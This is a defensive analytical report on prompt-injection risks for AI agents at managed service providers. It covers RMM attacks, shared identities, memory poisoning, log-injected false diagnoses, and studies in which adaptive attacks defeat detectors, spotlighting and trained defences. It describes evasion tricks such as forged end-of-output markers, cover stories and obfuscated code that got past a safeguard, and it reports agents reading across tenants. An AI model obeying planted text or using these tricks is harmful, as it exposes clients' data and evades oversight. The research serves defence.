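Malicious use is also hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Help Net Security's *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found attackers using legitimate RMM software in 45% of its endpoint-related incidents in the first quarter of 2026. That figure includes incidents in which attackers installed their own copy on a victim's machine, so it does not measure the share of attacks that came through an MSP.

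### Kaseya VSA and later RMM attacks

The best-known attack through MSP software began on 2 July 2021. Affiliates of the ransomware group REvil exploited a flaw in VSA, Kaseya's RMM product, on servers that customers ran themselves. They used VSA's standard functions to install ransomware on the managed machines, according to Kaseya's incident report, which TechTarget quotes. Kaseya found no evidence that anyone had modified VSA's code.

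Kaseya estimated that the attackers directly compromised fewer than 60 of its customers but affected up to 1,500 downstream businesses (Rapid7, 2021). At those upper limits, that is about 25 businesses for each compromised customer. Not all of these customers were MSPs. When the earlier count was about 50, Channel Futures put the number of MSPs at 35.

Kaseya pointed out that its customers managed 800,000 to 1,000,000 small businesses, so the attack affected only a small fraction of them. Some victims still suffered severe damage. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its 800 shops over the weekend because the cash registers stopped working, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021).

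Criminals have repeated the method with other products. In 2025, attackers gained access to an MSP's SimpleHelp RMM server and used it to install DragonForce ransomware on client machines, according to Sophos' *DragonForce actors target SimpleHelp vulnerabilities to attack MSP, customers*. TechRadar's *DragonForce ransomware hacks SimpleHelp RMM tool to attack MSPs* reports that they also used the server to collect device names, users and network connections from several clients. In August 2026, Huntress (2026) saw attackers exploit a flaw in N-able's N-central that gave them administrator access without a login. With that access, they could take remote control of client machines, including domain controllers.

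In November 2026, attackers used ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote access product, to run commands as System on groups of client machines, and installed their own remote access software on at least 288 machines at 48 organisations. IT Masters Mag's *Ataque a ScreenConnect compromete casi 300 equipos* reports that they reached about a third of the machines within ten minutes and all of them within about 90 minutes. Capstone Technologies Group's *ScreenConnect Attacks Breach MSPs and Impact Dozens of Organizations* gives an early count of at least six MSPs and 47 organisations.

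Huntress linked the commands to RMM+, a third-party extension that lets other software control ScreenConnect without a technician at the console. Splashtop's *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks* explains that two versions of RMM+ accepted an empty access key if the administrator had never set one. The extension also bypassed ScreenConnect's user accounts and multi-factor authentication. Splashtop sells a competing product, but its explanation follows Huntress's analysis.

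The attackers reached so many clients because the console was already connected to them. Cybernews' *IT firms and their clients hit* calls the malware a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The malware did contain code for spreading from a client's machine to the machine of a technician who connects to it, but Huntress had not seen this succeed.

Most of the RMM+ installations that Huntress examined were legitimate, typically added for a project and never removed. An AI agent's connection to an RMM system could be forgotten in the same way after a trial. Like those installations, the connection lets software issue commands without a technician's login.

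### One agent identity for all clients

The simplest way to connect an AI agent is to give it one account with rights in every client tenant. The provider then has only one login to set up, and the agent can work on any ticket. Vendors are making agents easier to connect. In November, Kaseya's *The Week In Breach News* (2026) invited readers to a workshop on connecting Claude to Kaseya's ticketing, RMM and documentation products. The invitation does not specify whether the connection uses one identity for all clients.

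Attackers have already exploited a shared software identity, although it belonged to a backup service, not an AI agent. ConnectWise Cloud Backup had standing permissions in its clients' Microsoft 365 tenants. In October 2026, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants with stolen credentials for several ConnectWise cloud applications. They made over 200 sign-ins in less than four minutes with four of these credentials, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. As with the stolen Drift tokens, the attackers did not need a user's password or second factor.

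ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that Huntress found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 tenants, and successful sign-ins in over 300. In two tenants that Huntress examined closely, the application gave itself the highest administrator role and then added secrets to other applications so that the attackers could return. ConnectWise warned that disabling its application would not undo such changes. It is not publicly known how the attackers stole the credentials or how many tenants they changed.

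Microsoft attributed the campaign to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group that used AI agents to automate its attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* reports 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute against the tenants. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* suggests that this figure comes from a separate password-guessing campaign, in which every attempt failed.

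With an AI agent, the attacker may not need to steal the credentials, because text that the agent reads can influence which client's data it requests. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, describe the resulting reach, in slightly simplified notation, as

Reach(p) = ⋃ Data(t), for all t in E(p)

where E(p) is the set of tenants that account p may enter. One successful injection can therefore expose the data of every tenant in E(p), even if the agent was working on a ticket from only one. As in the Jira demonstration, the server's permission check doesn't stop this.

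Baig and colleagues tested this in September with hotel data. Each agent worked for one hotel, but its account could also access others, and its tool let it choose the hotel. In 41 trials, the researchers gave agents a normal-sounding business request that involved another hotel's data. The agents queried that data in 26 trials, and the server supplied it every time. Claude Opus 5 queried it in all 18 of its trials, while three GPT-5.6 models never did in a combined 15 trials.

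When instructions were hidden in data that the tool returned, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them in 9 of 18 trials, and Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models never did. Claude Opus 5 still crossed the boundary when the request sounded like ordinary work. The tests show that an agent with a shared identity can read across tenants. They did not involve an MSP, and the agent's tools could only read the hotels' data, so applying the result to scripts and configuration changes is an inference.

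### Planted text in a shared knowledge base or memory

Giving the agent a separate identity for each client doesn't fully separate the clients if the agent uses one memory for all of them. After closing a ticket, the agent may save a note about the problem and its solution. When a new ticket arrives, it finds the most similar notes and adds them to its prompt.

Suppose an attacker plants a false explanation for a printing fault in a ticket from the dental practice, and the agent saves it in a note. A month later, a law firm served by the same MSP reports a similar fault. The agent retrieves the note and reads the attacker's explanation, even though the attacker never sent the law firm anything. The provider's filters may also miss the note, as they may miss a request from another agent.

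Researchers have demonstrated an attack, called MINJA, in which one user of a shared agent plants malicious records in its memory by asking ordinary-looking questions. The agent later uses those records when it answers someone else. *SMSR* (2026) reports that MINJA's injection success rate is about 98% in shared settings with GPT-4 and Claude. Keeping a separate memory for each user blocks this route, but *MemPoison* (2026) points out that an attacker can still poison a separate memory through emails, web pages or shared documents that the agent reads.

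Harm can pass from one user to another without an attacker. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on GPT-4o that shared either a memory or a conversation history between users. In one example, a user asked a hospital database for the number of patients "last year" and explained that this meant the past 12 months. The agent saved this explanation and applied it when a later user meant the calendar year, giving that user a wrong answer with no warning.

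Across three datasets, such harmless conventions changed between 57% and 71% of later results. These rates show how easily an agent can treat one user's rule as a general one, but they don't predict how often this happens in normal use, because the tests paired conventions designed to cause errors with related tasks. An MSP's clients have many rules of this kind, such as which machines nobody may restart during the day.

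A shared store can also leak one client's records during work for another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which dividing the store by user or checking who owned each record blocked this kind of leak. None of these studies tested an MSP's knowledge base, so the risk of contamination between an MSP's clients is inferred from contamination between users.

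### A fix learned at one client and reused at others

MSPs save time by solving a problem once and applying the solution across clients. An agent could do this automatically by turning a successful repair into a script or written procedure. If an attacker had manipulated the original diagnosis, the agent itself would spread the harmful fix to other clients.

The sequence would begin like the log attack on the dental practice's booking page. Once the agent applies the harmful fix, the attacker stops causing errors, which makes the fix look successful. The agent saves the fix as a procedure and uses it at the next client with similar errors. By then the attacker's original text may be gone, leaving only the procedure and a record that it worked.

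Nobody appears to have demonstrated this whole sequence in an MSP, but experiments support parts of it. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tested attacks in which planted content stays in an agent's stored state until a later, unrelated request activates it. Among conversation history, memory and reusable skills, skills were the most vulnerable overall. Delayed attacks could still succeed against agents that resisted attacks within a single interaction.

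Yang and colleagues also found that agents applied one user's workflow to another user's task, which changed between 44% and 67% of results. They had a language model remove user-specific details from each interaction before saving it. This reduced contamination of all kinds from 57% to 6% in Slack conversations, but only from 71% to 33% in one of the hospital databases, where the memory also contained program code. Saved repair scripts may therefore be harder to clean than written notes.

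### A worked example with 60 clients

Suppose an agent serves 60 clients and one planted text succeeds with probability 0.088, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 ran the planted command in LogJack. Assume that a success gives the attacker access to every client the agent's identity can reach. With one identity for all clients, the expected number of clients reached is

60 × 0.088 = 5.28

With one identity per client and no shared memory, the expected number of clients reached is 0.088. Separate identities therefore reduce it by a factor of 60, although the agent is just as likely to follow the planted text.

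With a shared identity, the attacker reaches no clients in 91.2% of attempts and all 60 in the other 8.8%, which averages to 5.3 clients per attempt. A provider could therefore see many attempts fail before one reaches every client.

A shared memory makes separate identities less effective. Let q be the probability that a text which succeeds at the first client also reaches and succeeds at any given other client through the shared memory. The expected number of clients reached is then

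0.088 × (1 + 59q)

If q is 0.1, the result is 0.61, about seven times as high as without the shared memory. If q is 1, the result is again 5.28, so the separate identities give no protection. No published study has measured q for an MSP.

An attacker can also try more than once. If ten attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.088)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The table shows the expected number of clients reached, assuming no shared memory and that the attacker makes every attempt at the same client.

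| Agent's identity | One attempt | Ten independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One for all 60 clients | 5.3 | 36 |
| One per client | 0.088 | 0.60 |

Real attempts are not independent, because the same model tends to respond to the same text the same way, as GPT-4o did in LogJack. The 8.8% rate is an average over 32 texts, some of which may work much better than others. In the extreme case, 8.8% of texts would always work and the rest never would. An attacker who picked one text at random and repeated it ten times would then still have only an 8.8% chance of success, while one who tried ten different texts would have about a 60% chance.

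The rate is also uncertain. Shah gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.9% to 14.2%, which would put the chance of success in ten independent attempts between about 39% and 78%. This range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated trials of the same text as independent.

An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than 60%. But a failed attempt may alert the provider, which could block the attacker before the tenth attempt.

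Separate identities offer less protection if the attacker can plant the text at all 60 clients. The expected number of clients reached is then 5.3 again, even without a shared memory. If all 60 agents use the same model and instructions, a text that works on one will probably work on many of the others. But the attacker would first need a way to write to each client's tickets or logs, and 60 attempts give the provider more chances to notice the attack.

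## Defences that filter the text or harden the model

Before an agent's model reads text from an outsider, software can remove the text, mark it as untrusted, or scan it for signs of prompt injection. The model's developer can also train it to ignore instructions that appear in data. None of these measures changes the agent's tools or permissions, so an attack that gets through can do as much damage as before.

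Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratory tests between 2025 and 2026. None of the tests ran on an MSP's systems, and many used a fixed set of attack texts.

### Removing the text that outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to defend against their own log attack. It relies on operations agents rarely needing the exact words an outsider typed. To diagnose failing logins, for example, an agent needs to know that someone tried many unknown usernames, but usually not what those usernames were.

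AIOpsShield first has to find out which log fields an outsider can write to. It does this before the agent goes into service:

1. The crawler from AIOpsDoom records the requests that the application accepts. The defender can add any that the crawler missed.
2. The fuzzer sends malformed requests, as in the attack, but they contain a harmless, unique marker instead of a false diagnosis.
3. AIOpsShield collects all the resulting logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including slightly altered forms such as different capitalisation. An outsider can write to any field that contains it.
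4. A language model writes a template for each type of entry that contains the marker. The template separates the fixed wording from the variable fields and gives each field a label, such as "username". AIOpsShield classes the fields that held the marker as untrusted.

A template that fits a simple marker might fail when an attacker's text contains punctuation, so AIOpsShield replaces the marker with five random strings of printable characters and requires one template to match all five versions. If the template fails, the program sends the error back to the language model, which tries again. For telemetry in a strict format such as JSON, ordinary software derives the structure, and the language model only supplies the labels. An attacker can't influence this phase because the telemetry contains no text from outsiders yet.

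Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield checks every log entry before the agent receives it and replaces the untrusted fields with labels. In the paper's example, a failed login had a false diagnosis in the username field, and the agent saw only that "User#12" was not registered. The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors. The original log stays unchanged, and a technician can read it.

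The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel site. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated the attacks that had succeeded in 90% of trials, and none succeeded. The attacker did not adapt to the defence, but that matters less here than for a classifier, because AIOpsShield replaces everything in a covered field, however the attacker words it. An adaptive attacker would have to find a field that the setup missed or an input that doesn't fit the template. The researchers think the defender has the advantage because they can read the application's source code. But the researchers can't guarantee that the templates handle every input, so they recommend that a person check the templates.

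AIOpsShield seemed to reduce the agent's performance very little. On twelve benchmark tasks with no attacker, the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 of 36 with it. However, the tasks covered only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured network port and an unregistered database user, and neither requires the agent to read what a visitor typed. The agent also failed five of the twelve tasks in every run, with or without AIOpsShield, so those tasks could not have shown a loss.

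Some faults depend on the removed text. Suppose the dental practice's booking page crashes whenever a patient's surname contains an apostrophe. With AIOpsShield, the agent would see that certain names cause errors, but not what those names have in common, so a technician would have to look at the original log.

The method is also unsuitable for tickets, because an agent that received "Message#7" instead of the receptionist's email would have nothing to work on. Alert triage has the same problem, since it often needs the attacker's text as evidence. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work against AI systems in a SOC too, but their defence would be harder to apply there. The defence also can't sanitise log messages without a recognisable structure, or text that reaches the agent through a malicious tool.

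The setup sends many malformed requests to each application, so an MSP would need permission from the client and perhaps from the company that hosts the website. New types of log message might need new templates after a software update, but many clients use the same products, so the MSP could probably reuse some templates.

### Marking text as untrusted

When the agent needs the outsider's text, the developer can leave it in place and tell the model how to treat it. The tags that Pandey and Bhujang put around log fields are a simple version of this. Spotlighting, a more developed technique, uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Microsoft uses spotlighting together with its injection detector, Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers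 Press AI Weak Spots*.

Both techniques work well against known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, chat and other office tools. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with the benchmark's fixed attack texts.

But a marker is only text, and the model may ignore it. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, 2025) reports this problem in CAI, a framework for AI agents that test computer systems for vulnerabilities. CAI labelled all server responses as data, but the agent still followed instructions in them. The researchers think the label even made the content look more trustworthy, though they didn't compare runs with and without it. Some of their attack texts began with a fake line marking the end of the tool's output, so that the rest seemed to come from outside the labelled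 passage.

Developers could prevent that forgery by using a random marker that the attacker can't guess. This would not stop an attacker who stays within the marked passage and makes the harmful action seem necessary for the user's task. One text that defeated prompt sandwiching claimed that the user's access had to be validated first, and that this required inviting an outsider to the company's chat. Repeating the user's request didn't help, because the agent treated the invitation as a step in carrying out that request.

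### Injection detectors

An injection detector is a classifier that scans text for signs of prompt injection before or after the model sees it. Developers often build one by training a small language model on harmless prompts and known attacks. If the detector flags the text, the surrounding software can block it. An MSP can add one without changing the agent or its model, which makes it one of the easiest defences to deploy.

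Two studies tested detectors on planted logs. Pasquini and colleagues reused the attacks from their main experiment and ran three detectors on every line of output their agents received. In LogJack, Shah sent each log to several detectors and recorded their verdicts without blocking anything. The table combines the results.

| Detector | Study | Planted texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | AIOpsDoom | 0% |
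| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | AIOpsDoom | 0% |
| DataSentinel | AIOpsDoom | 15% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | LogJack | 1 of 32 |
| Google Model Armor | LogJack | 0 of 32 |
| Protect AI's open-source classifier | LogJack | 1 of 32 |

Amazon's detector is missing because it did not inspect the results of tool calls, which is how the agent received the logs. An MSP should therefore check which of an agent's inputs a detector scans.

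The only text that Prompt Shields detected in LogJack was openly labelled as a system override. GPT-4o refused to follow that text in all five trials, so for that model the detector would have blocked an attack that failed without it.

Shah reports that the detectors caught the same texts when he presented them without the surrounding log, although he gives no figures. He thinks that timestamps, service names and error messages make a planted command look like normal operational text. This is plausible, since developers train detectors mainly on phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". When Shah reported the Model Armor result, Google replied that its reward programme for reported flaws did not cover ways around its AI guardrails.

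Unlike an ordinary classifier, DataSentinel asks a specially trained model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text under examination. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has presumably diverted it from its task. A false diagnosis can pass this test because it doesn't tell the model to do anything else. The diagnosis only becomes harmful when an agent is looking for a fault to repair.

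A stricter detector would flag more harmless text, because genuine logs and tickets also contain repair instructions. If a provider's agents read a million log lines a day and the detector wrongly flagged one in 10,000, technicians would have to check 100 false alarms a day. In the AIOpsDoom tests, the detectors raised no false alarms but missed nearly every attack.

Detection must also happen before the agent acts, and in Salt Labs' email attack on Manus it came too late. According to TechRadar, a security mechanism had stopped Manus from following the researchers' first hidden instruction. They then disguised the instruction using an unusual way of writing JavaScript with only a few distinct characters. Manus apparently ran the text as code while trying to decode it, and only then warned the user. The test code was harmless.

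If an MSP's agent resets a password or runs a script on a server, a late warning still helps the technician respond, but the attacker may already have used the new access.

### Layered filters in a security-testing agent

Since each filter misses some attacks, developers often combine several. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning did this for CAI after showing how a malicious server could take over the agent testing it. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops CAI.

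In the attack, the agent requests a page from the server. The page contains a note about a supposed vulnerability and an encoded command. The agent mistakes the command for evidence, decodes it and prepares to run it. Running it would open a connection that the attacker could use to control the tester's machine. An agent that investigates suspicious links for a SOC could face the same attack.

The researchers wrote 14 attack texts and tried each ten times. Without the new defences, 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded, usually within 30 seconds. They then added four layers:

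- The agent runs in a container, which separates it from the rest of the machine.
- The tool that downloads web content returns an error if the content matches a known attack pattern, and labels everything else as data.
- Another check stops the agent from saving scripts that decode and run a hidden command.
- Pattern checks and a language model examine the agent's input, and further checks block certain dangerous commands in its output.

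None of the 140 attempts succeeded against these defences. The defences added an average delay of about 12 milliseconds, which is short enough for routine use.

The result is weak evidence about new attacks, however, because Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning used the same 14 texts before and after adding the defences. One of the rules looks for a phrase that appears in their own attack texts, so an attacker who knew the rule could choose other words. They acknowledge that the defences are fragile and that new model capabilities may create ways around them. They also don't report what each layer contributed. The container and the command checks limit what the agent can do, so they might still help when the text filters fail.

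### Models trained to resist

Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions injected into the data it reads. They generate examples that contain such instructions and train the model to carry on with the user's request. This training probably explains why standard injection phrases failed in the AIOpsDoom experiments.

Two published methods, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train models in this way. The MetaSecAlign paper reports that 2% of attacks using AgentDojo's fixed texts succeeded. This shows that the model can resist attacks similar to those it has seen, but an attacker will look for others.

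Researchers encountered the same problem with image classifiers years earlier. Training a classifier on a fixed collection of manipulated images gave little protection against new manipulations. According to Nasr and colleagues, classifiers became meaningfully resistant only when developers searched for new attacks against the current model throughout training. Even then, they resisted only the kinds of attack included in that search.

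### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against an attacker who keeps trying. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Many members of Nasr's team work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which have no obvious interest in exaggerating the weakness of language models.

Their automated attacks follow a loop. A program proposes several attack texts, sends them to the defended system, scores the results and uses the most promising texts to write new ones. In one version, a language model suggests changes to the best texts so far. In another, the attacking model is trained on the scores with reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the attack that seemed most likely to work against each defence and also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

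Ten of the defences address prompt injection. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Separates trusted and untrusted text with markers | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
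| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether a model still repeats a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The other two defences are meant to stop users from jailbreaking a model, and the attacks succeeded against them in 98% and 100% of cases. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested them on different benchmarks and models.

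Many successful texts contained no obvious sign of an attack. One that passed Protect AI's detector claimed that, under company policy, anyone who rescheduled an appointment had to delete a temporary tracking file. A detector cannot check whether such a policy exists. An MSP's tickets contain many similar statements about clients' rules, most of them true.

MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with one to summarise the material that the tools returned. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, those calls probably came from an instruction in the material. An attacker who knew this added a sentence telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the harmful part. The agent then did not make the harmful tool calls in the second run, so MELON did not detect the attack. A false diagnosis might go undetected even without such a sentence, because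 an agent asked only for a summary has no repair to carry out.

People were even better at finding attacks than the automated search. On a selected subset of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while at least one participant succeeded in every case. The participants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching. Combining several detectors did not stop the adaptive attacks either.

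In an earlier study of agents, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%.

These attackers had advantages that an outsider writing to an MSP's help desk would lack. For example, the search program used against the detectors received a confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. But an attacker who buys the same product can practise on it, as Tenet did.

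Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the attacks that researchers have found on public web pages. Using a detector would be a mistake only if the provider gave an agent more rights because of it.

### Resistance figures for current models

Newer models resist injections much better than those in most of the studies above. The best recent comparison uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic published the results in July 2026 with the release of Claude Opus 5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the main figures. Each figure is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once within 15 attempts.

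| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

Gray Swan designed the benchmark, but the comparison comes from a company that sells one of the models. Still, the differences are large and suggest that the choice of model matters. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra may be more or less resistant than those tested.

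The number of attempts matters as much as the model. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded only 0.2% of the time, a tenth of the rate for 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for more attempts from an earlier Gray Swan test. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate after a hundred would have been

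1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The actual rate was much lower, so some cases must have been far harder to attack than others. In more than a third of cases, even a hundred attempts failed. A provider therefore can't tell from an average rate whether its own agent resembles the easy cases or the hard ones.

Results also depend on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports test results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed, even without additional safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A support agent that reads tickets and runs scripts works in a different environment from either test, so neither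 result predicts how it would behave.

Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a strong result, but if the scenarios were independent and typical of real attacks, it would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers would also concentrate on whatever the scenarios left out. The same article reports that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

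Outside researchers are still finding attacks that work on recent products. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how instructions scattered through a software library's source code made Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run an attacker's code while checking the library for security problems. The affected models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In November 2026, the security company NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could extract private conversations from Meta's Muse agent without triggering a request for approval, as The Hacker News' *Prompt Injection* (2026) reports. This was a laboratory demonstration, and Meta has since fixed the weaknesses.

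The Gray Swan figures also don't reveal how often Opus 5 would accept a false diagnosis or a cover story about routine maintenance.

Even if the Gray Swan rates applied to an MSP, the choice of model would matter less than how the provider sets up the agent's accounts. In the earlier example of 60 clients, if the agent used one identity for all of them, an attacker who made 15 attempts at one client would reach an expected 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 clients with Opus 5 and 60 × 0.20 = 12 with GPT-5.6 Sol. With a separate identity for each client and no shared memory, the expected number for GPT-5.6 Sol would be 0.2, which is lower than the 1.2 for Opus 5 with a shared identity.

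## Defences that limit what the agent can do

No filter or model tested so far stops every planted text, so a provider has to plan for some getting through. Limits on the agent's tools, accounts and commands still hold when that happens, because conventional software enforces them whatever the model outputs. In a sponsored 2026 article for SC Media, an author from Sophos compares this approach with how companies began to treat malware about a decade ago. They stopped expecting to block every malicious program and started limiting what an attacker could reach after getting in.

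Most of these limits apply least privilege, which means giving an account or agent only the rights its task needs. A valid login doesn't do this by itself. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. In the Jira and Now Assist attacks, the agents took harmful actions under valid logins.

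The evidence for these controls is mainly simulations, small tests and arguments about design, none of them from an MSP. Bilal and colleagues note that AIOpsDoom tested manipulated telemetry directly on operations agents, but that much of the other evidence comes from general-purpose agents. They found no basis for estimating how safe operations agents are in production.

### One harmful fix and four controls

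In the earlier example of the log planted on the dental practice's booking page, the agent accepts the attacker's claim that the web server is outdated. It then tries to add an outside software source and install an update from it with administrator rights.

An agent with only read-only tools can't apply a fix itself. It can recommend one in a ticket, and a technician may still apply it by hand. The agent may also leak data if it can reply to outsiders, so the provider should treat sending a message as a change too.

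If the agent has only read-only tools, a technician has to carry out every repair. Suppose the provider instead lets the agent make changes, using a separate short-lived identity for each client. When the alert arrives, conventional software looks up which client owns the server and issues a login that works only in that client's tenant and expires after 30 minutes. The model can't choose the client, unlike the agents in the hotel test.

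The agent can now install the attacker's software on the dental practice's server, and the attacker may take control of the server. But the agent can't use the same login to change anything at the law firm. The login's short lifetime also limits what a thief can do with it. By contrast, the stolen Drift tokens worked for at least ten days. But expiry doesn't remove software the agent has already installed.

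The provider can also keep the login credential out of the model's prompt. The SC Media article describes a separate program that takes the credential from a secure store and adds it to the agent's request. However, the agent still writes the request's address, so planted text could make it send the request, with the credential attached, to the attacker's server. A "sealed" tool prevents this by letting the agent choose only the tool and its parameters. A broker program holds the credential and makes the call in a fixed format to an approved address. The article's author found no single project that offers this in full.

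A rule engine checks each command before it runs. Shah proposes letting reads run automatically, holding changes for approval, and blocking shell commands and changes to permissions. These rules would block an attempt to add the software source through a shell. If the agent had a narrower tool for installing updates, a rule could compare the source with an approved list and reject it. The engine doesn't have to recognise the injection in either case.

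But rules cover only what their author anticipated. The attacker could instead recommend an older, vulnerable version of the web server from the official source, which a rule about sources would allow. Another rule could forbid older versions, but reverting to one is sometimes the right fix, so the provider may want a technician to decide.

How well human approval works depends on what the technician sees. A request to "update the web server to fix connection errors" looks routine, and the agent may have added true details that make it more convincing. If the request also shows the exact command, the address of the software source and the original log entry, the technician has a better chance of noticing that a website visitor wrote the repair advice. The technician must also approve the request through their own login, because in the ServiceNow attack the agent asked the attacker to confirm.

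### Rules in software and checks by a model

The framework *A2AS* (2025) proposes similar limits for agents that monitor and repair systems, including read-only access to logs, limited rights to write files, and a list of permitted commands. A list of permitted commands is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because an attacker can write the same shell command in many ways. Shah expects a rule engine to prevent most of the attacks in LogJack, but he didn't test one.

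Some designs use a language model to enforce the rules. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC*, a September 2026 preprint by Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, combines a language model with fixed rules in what it calls a neurosymbolic framework. First, rules in the SIEM mask known injection phrases in log fields and shorten very long entries. A language model then checks each alert for planted instructions before the main analysis. After the analysis, the same model checks that the answer has the right format and contains a permitted action. The permitted actions are blocking an address, deleting a file, stopping a process and doing nothing.

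The researchers planted 20 attack texts in synthetic alerts and used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model. The fixed rules caught 3 of the texts, and the model's checks caught 18. Of the two that got past the model, one was written to make it misuse a tool and the other overrode its instructions.

With only 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the model's detection rate runs from about 68% to 99%. The test also favoured the defence because it used open orders, role-playing requests and commands, but no false diagnoses or cover stories, which fooled models much more often in other studies. Gazani and colleagues also report no false-alarm rate for harmless logs.

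The permitted-action check uses Gemma itself to test whether its answer contains one of the four actions, so planted text that misleads the model during the analysis might also mislead it during the check. A few lines of conventional code could reliably compare the action with the list instead. The check also doesn't cover the action's target, so an attacker could stay within the rules by making the agent delete an important file or block a client's own address.

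A provider should use conventional software for every check that has a definite answer, such as checks on the client, the action, the target machine and the software source. A model can assess the rest, but its approval shouldn't give an action more permissions than the rules allow.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

A developer can also arrange the agent so that outsiders' text never reaches the model that chooses the actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. In all six, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. The researchers think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so each design makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

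| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice if it is in the request itself |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and another step combines the answers | Falsify the answer about its own document |
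| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads that text but has no tools | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes untrusted text to models without tools | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request from the prompt once the model has turned it into, for example, a database query | Influence that first step |

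For example, a user might ask an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model makes its plan before opening the calendar. It will read today's entries and send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can alter the text of that email, but it can't add a second email or change the recipient.

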